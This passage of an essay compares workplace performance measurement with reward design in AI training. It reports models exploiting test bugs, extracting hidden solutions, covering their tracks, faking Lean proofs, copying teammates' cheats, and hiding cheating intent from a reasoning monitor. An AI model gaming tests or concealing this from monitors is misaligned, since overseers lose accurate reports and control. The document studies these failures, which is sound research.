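The paper also argues that hacking gets worse as systems gain tools, because the number of pairs of tools grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If a fixed share of these pairs create problems that need their own checks, the designers' testing budget won't keep up. That seems plausible for some tools, but a single test of the final result may catch many of these problems.

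### Cheating by current models

Recent studies show finished models exploiting the tests they face. They do not show which rewards in training produced the habit.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report, which is a reason for some caution, though the finding is unfavorable to the company. The test used more than 100 coding tasks to estimate how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

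According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. Extracting the hidden solutions resembles what Gottfredson calls a breach of test security, where candidates know the questions beforehand. This contaminates the score, which then partly reflects access to the answers. Trying to cover its tracks is closer to tampering, because it interferes with METR's attempt to tell real successes from false ones.

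*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating under more controlled conditions. AI agents received programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited altering the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for just that input.

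Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In an early experiment, 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In a later comparison, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when given a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without that sentence. The two groups differed in both the sentence and whether the agents worked in teams, but the low rate among lone agents in the earlier experiment suggests that the sentence mattered more. Gottfredson warns of similar gaming at work when people's scores start to carry consequences.

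Cheating then spread through teams that shared a record of their work. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record later cheated.

The effect varied with the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. In another, with networks of 256 agents and no acceptance labels, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Vaid did not train any of the models during the experiments, so the spread came from what the agents read.

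The faulty test is contaminated because passing it requires an error. The tests are also deficient because they cover only a few inputs, so they don't distinguish a working program from one that handles only those inputs. An agent that writes code just for the faulty test's input exploits both flaws. Rewriting the test file, which Vaid also counts as cheating, is tampering.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case that is harder to classify. The agents wrote mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The grader blocked four Lean commands, but not the one that allowed this. It automatically added each accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the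 group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The check was deficient because it compared only the theorem's wording and missed the change in meaning. But the agents also changed the question after the grader had set it, which is a form of tampering.

### Where the psychologists' categories do not fit

Brogden and Taylor's four kinds of bias describe how a fixed measure differs from good performance. They don't obviously cover people changing the measure, which also happens in workplaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. Her rating would have been wrong even if the test had covered every important skill and nothing else. Psychologists know about such cases but usually treat them as a matter of test security, separate from what a criterion should contain.

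The line between tampering and ordinary gaming is not always clear for AI systems. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special kind of reward hacking, and note that a reward could in principle penalize it if the designers measured its effects. An agent would then lose points for editing a test file, and one could also call a reward that ignores such edits deficient.

A measure can also become more deficient even if no one changes it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium* suggests that as systems become more capable, their work becomes longer and more complicated, and the same judge catches less of what matters. For example, a judge who can follow a ten-line program may miss a serious error in a ten-thousand-line one, even with the same rubric. The paper also conjectures, without a full proof, that beyond some level of ability a system would gain more by making its work hard to judge than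 by improving it.

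## Which workplace remedies carry over to AI training

Employers have tried many ways to limit the damage from flawed measures, such as using several raters, keeping tests secret and paying smaller bonuses. Whether these remedies would help in AI training depends partly on how much a reward resembles a worker's pay.

### Contracts, pay and selection

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward to an employment contract. No contract covers everything that might happen, because people can't foresee every event, and writing terms for the events they do foresee takes time and money. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 makes no exception for a hurricane that destroys the crop. Designers have the same trouble with rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard flawed rewards as normal and largely unavoidable.

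Contracts work fairly well despite their gaps because people fill them in. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. She walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she might lose money or her job if she broke it, and she would probably feel bad. A robot trained on a reward for boxes alone would ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult norms from outside the reward. They don't think designers can just write the norms into the reward, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, a broken vase hardly matters if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, but it may matter if the patients consider the vase sacred.

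Their argument predates today's language models, which have learned from enough human writing to recognize that people don't like broken vases. But a model that recognizes a norm may not follow it. In Vaid's experiments, most agents that saw a teammate's cheating get accepted also cheated, despite explicit instructions not to.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual incentives will work on AI agents. Bonuses and fines influence people because people want money, but an AI agent arguably has no self-interest. Giving it some could backfire, since it might put its own wealth ahead of its user's interests. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation, as when a chatbot misstates the refund policy in an unfamiliar case.

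This objection is strong against paying a finished chatbot but weaker against rewards in training, because training changes the chatbot whether or not it wants anything and can also teach it the refund policy.

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training reinforces the behaviour that earned a high reward, but the model does not receive the reward as a worker receives wages, and does not necessarily aim for it. For example, rewarding a model for picking up trash strengthens whatever in the model made it recognise trash and move towards it.

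On this reading, training resembles selecting workers more than paying them. Suppose the online shop tries out 100 workers and keeps the ten with the best star averages. This may not have motivated anyone, and the ten may be quick, charming or honest for reasons of their own. But if charm raises the ratings, the shop will end up with charming workers, so reward designers have good reason to share the psychologists' worry about contaminated hiring criteria. The comparison is imperfect, because training repeats the selection many times and can build behaviour that no early attempt showed.

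A trained model might still come to pursue reward, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of similar motivations. A reward-seeking chatbot would be more like an employee working for a bonus, and might behave well only when it expected someone to score it. *Fitness-Seekers* also suggests that a model might instead want to be deployed, regardless of reward.

AI designers can test a model in ways that employers can't test a worker. They can copy it, run it a thousand times on the same request, change one word and run it again, and inspect what happens inside it. A manager can't have a worker repeat the same day with an easier customer. But every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a mistake that one worker would make with a few customers can affect every customer.

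### Paying agents that are already trained

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) simulated an AI agent working through 3,000 tasks under different pay schemes. In one scheme, the agent received a bonus whenever it claimed success, without any check on the claim. Its true success rate was 54.7%, compared with 54.4% without bonuses.

A simulation like Su's can show that certain assumptions lead to a result, and how much the result depends on the chosen numbers. It can't show how real AI agents respond to bonuses, because Su had to program the response. The simulated agent weighs effort against expected reward. When a bonus is given without checking the claim, a false claim earns as much as a true one, so the agent has little reason to try harder.

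It can also show which part of a complicated scheme produces the gain. When Su added checks and rewarded only verified success, the success rate rose to 63.2%, but the checks added so much cost that the value produced per unit of cost fell from 7.09 to 5.06. A fuller scheme reached 81.1% and a value of 16.67 per unit of cost. Most of that gain came from matching each task with suitable computing power and permissions, and changing the size of the bonus had no clear effect. The workplace equivalent is assigning work well rather than motivating people.

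Su also gave 60 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings, to real language models. A model told that its bonus and continued employment depended on success solved 86.7% of the tasks, compared with 90% without the message, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowing a second try after a failure raised success to 100%, at nearly five times the cost. This result fits Kolt's point about competence. The experiment is only weak evidence about incentives, because most of the tasks were too easy to show an improvement and the promised bonus did not exist.

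### Several raters and several measures

Averaging several people's ratings reduces the errors they don't share. Suppose each rater's score is true performance plus a personal error, and the two have equal variance. One rater's score then correlates .71 with true performance, and the average of three raters correlates .87. Now suppose the raters also share a bias of the same variance, such as a liking for smooth talkers. The correlations fall to .58 for one rater and .65 for three, and adding more raters cannot raise the correlation above .71.

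Using several measures can also draw attention to neglected parts of a job. Manheim points out that a school judged only on reading and arithmetic has no incentive to teach science or art, so even a crude measure of those subjects may help. But testing more subjects doesn't stop cheating if students can cheat on every test in the same way.

Designers can likewise average the scores of several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that this reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the reward models made some of the same errors. Panels of AI judges also share biases.

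Combining different kinds of measure is more promising. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* adds together a rubric score, an overall score and the results of programs that check explicit requirements, such as a word limit. On a benchmark that tests how well rewards rank answers, a judge model scored 80.0 alone and 85.1 as part of this combination. The biggest gain was on precise instructions, where programs are especially useful. But the same judge supplied the rubric and overall scores, so those two may share its biases.

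Training on the combined reward raised the average score across five benchmarks for all four models tested, by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The gains are measured against each model's scores before training, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from combining the measures.

Designers can also change how the rater works internally, which employers can't do with a supervisor. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Training pushes information that predicts human preferences into one part and irrelevant features, such as length, into the other. The reward depends only on the first part. The resulting reward models were less sensitive to length and flattery, and the systems trained on them performed better. But the method learns what is relevant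 from people's choices, so if raters consistently prefer flattering answers, the reward model may still reward flattery.

### Fresh and hidden tests

A worker who knows exactly what a test covers can prepare for that and neglect everything else. To prevent this, employers can write new questions, keep their measures secret, or choose each measure's weight at random after the work is done. Manheim warns that workers can work out secret measures by noticing who gets rewarded, and that random weights can seem unfair. Workers who can't tell what the employer wants may also lose motivation.

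Fairness to the worker is less of a concern with a model, and designers can easily hold back some tasks as a check. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used held-back tasks to compare methods for improving an agent's "harness", the instructions, tools and memory that surround a language model. The model stays fixed, so this is not training in the usual sense, but repeatedly adjusting a harness to do well on certain tasks carries a similar risk that the improvement won't extend to others.

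The Meta-Harness method raised the average score across five kinds of work from 54.6 to 60.7 on the tasks used for tuning, but only from 44.2 to 46.5 on held-out tasks. For knowledge work, the score rose from 51.7 to 58.3 on the tuning tasks but fell from 40.0 to 36.0 on the held-out ones. That fall may be only two tasks, since every held-out knowledge work score is an even number, which suggests a set of 50. The average across all five kinds of work is better evidence that gains on tuning tasks only partly carry over to held-out ones.

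Held-out tasks show whether a system has adapted too closely to particular questions, but not whether the scoring is sound. A judge that rewards flattery will also reward it on new questions. The tasks also lose their value if designers keep using them to choose between versions, so Chen and colleagues used a separate set for that. Designers also have to protect the answers, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden solutions.

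### Weaker incentives and limits on training

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when a bonus for one task draws effort away from others, the best bonus may be small or zero. Manheim suggests paying workers for reaching a standard instead of for every extra unit, so that a salesperson who has met the standard has less reason to pressure customers. But a limit can become a target. Manheim cites limits on flight crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible.

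Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the argument for weaker incentives to self-driving cars. Speed is easy to reward, but cooperation with other drivers is hard to measure. Designers may have to reward speed less strongly than they could, so that an unreliable reward for cooperation still has some effect on how the car drives.

A more common method in language model training is to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the standard objective:

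objective = average reward − λ × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how much the model's outputs differ from those of the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference. Suppose the shop's chatbot initially flatters customers in 10% of its answers, and a flattering answer earns one extra point. Maximizing this objective raises the share of flattering answers to 23% if λ is 1, and to 94% if λ is 0.2.

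The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows good changes as much as bad ones. If 10% of the answers were initially correct and a correct answer earned one extra point, a penalty weight (λ) of 1 would let the share of correct answers rise to only 23%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve true performance at a given distance from the starting model.

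A fixed salary works only if the worker will do a reasonable job anyway. Similarly, a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to where it began, works only if the starting model already behaves well. If the starting chatbot bluffs constantly, the penalty will preserve the bluffing.

### Judging behaviour instead of results

The psychologist John Campbell defined job performance as behaviour that is under a worker's control and relevant to the employer's goals. This definition excludes results, because they also depend on luck and other people. A salesperson may work well in a recession and still sell little. Similarly, when a customer calls a shop about a late delivery, a supervisor using this definition should rate the customer-service worker on what they did on the call, without lowering the rating because the courier was late.

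Luck is less of a problem with a chatbot, because designers can run it many times on the same task and average the results. But a chatbot can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and rewarding the answer would reinforce that reasoning too. Designers can instead reward each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions and another on final answers. When each model chose the best of many solutions to every problem, the one trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other. This shows that judging steps can help in choosing between solutions, but not that it is safe to train a model on those judgements.

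Chen and colleagues separate behaviour from results in another way. Their judge sees what an agent did but not whether it succeeded, and marks each rubric item as satisfied, violated or not applicable. Hiding the result should prevent a kind of halo effect, in which a success makes every earlier step look sensible. Results still matter because the method keeps only rubric items that help distinguish failed attempts from successful ones.

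Judging behaviour works less well when the behaviour can be faked. Workers may look busy when a supervisor walks past, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal how it reached an answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model in training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough training, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

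Prescribing behaviour can also rule out better methods. In Manheim's example, measuring teachers by their hours in the classroom discourages them from preparing lessons. Similarly, rewarding familiar reasoning steps might penalise an original proof.

### Changing the criterion as performance changes

What an employer needs to measure may change as workers gain experience. Knowing the refund rules may separate good new workers from bad ones, but after a year everyone knows them, and handling unusual complaints matters more. Psychologists call such changes "dynamic criteria". In *The Concept of Dynamic Criteria*, Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander (1985) criticised the idea for mixing up three claims: that average performance changes over time, that the ranking of workers changes, and that a hiring test's correlation with performance changes. They concluded that the evidence was weak and that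 measurement problems could explain many of the apparent changes.

The distinction is also useful in AI training. Average performance is supposed to change during training, so a rising score on a fixed rubric is no reason to redefine good work. The rubric does need review if different attempts all score nearly the same on it.

Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a model is likely to produce. Even an accurate reward model can do this, because scores of 0.51 and 0.50 may rank two answers correctly but barely separate them. In their theorem, the minimum training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum ten times longer. They also prove that a reward model can separate one language model's answers well and another's hardly at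 all. The same could happen with early and late versions of one model.

Chen and colleagues propose RuHarness, a method that revises its rubric after each round. A new item starts on probation and becomes active if it helps to explain failures. It goes dormant when those failures stop and becomes active again if they recur. RuHarness raised the average held-out score to 53.7 with one language model and 38.0 with another, compared with 49.2 and 32.7 for the best competing methods. The competing methods differed in other ways too, so revising the rubric may not account for the whole advantage. Chen and colleagues cite other systems, such as EvoRubrics and DynamicRubric, that revise rubrics while training the model itself.

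The main danger of revising a rubric is that the new version will fail to penalize the system's mistakes, as happened with some of RubricCraft's harmful repairs. RuHarness guards against this by keeping the definition of task success fixed. It changes the harness only if success on a separate set of tasks rises by more than five percentage points. Revising a rubric also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* avoids that problem by writing its rubrics before training and applying them unchanged to every attempt. However, a rubric written in advance can't include an item for a failure that first appears during training.
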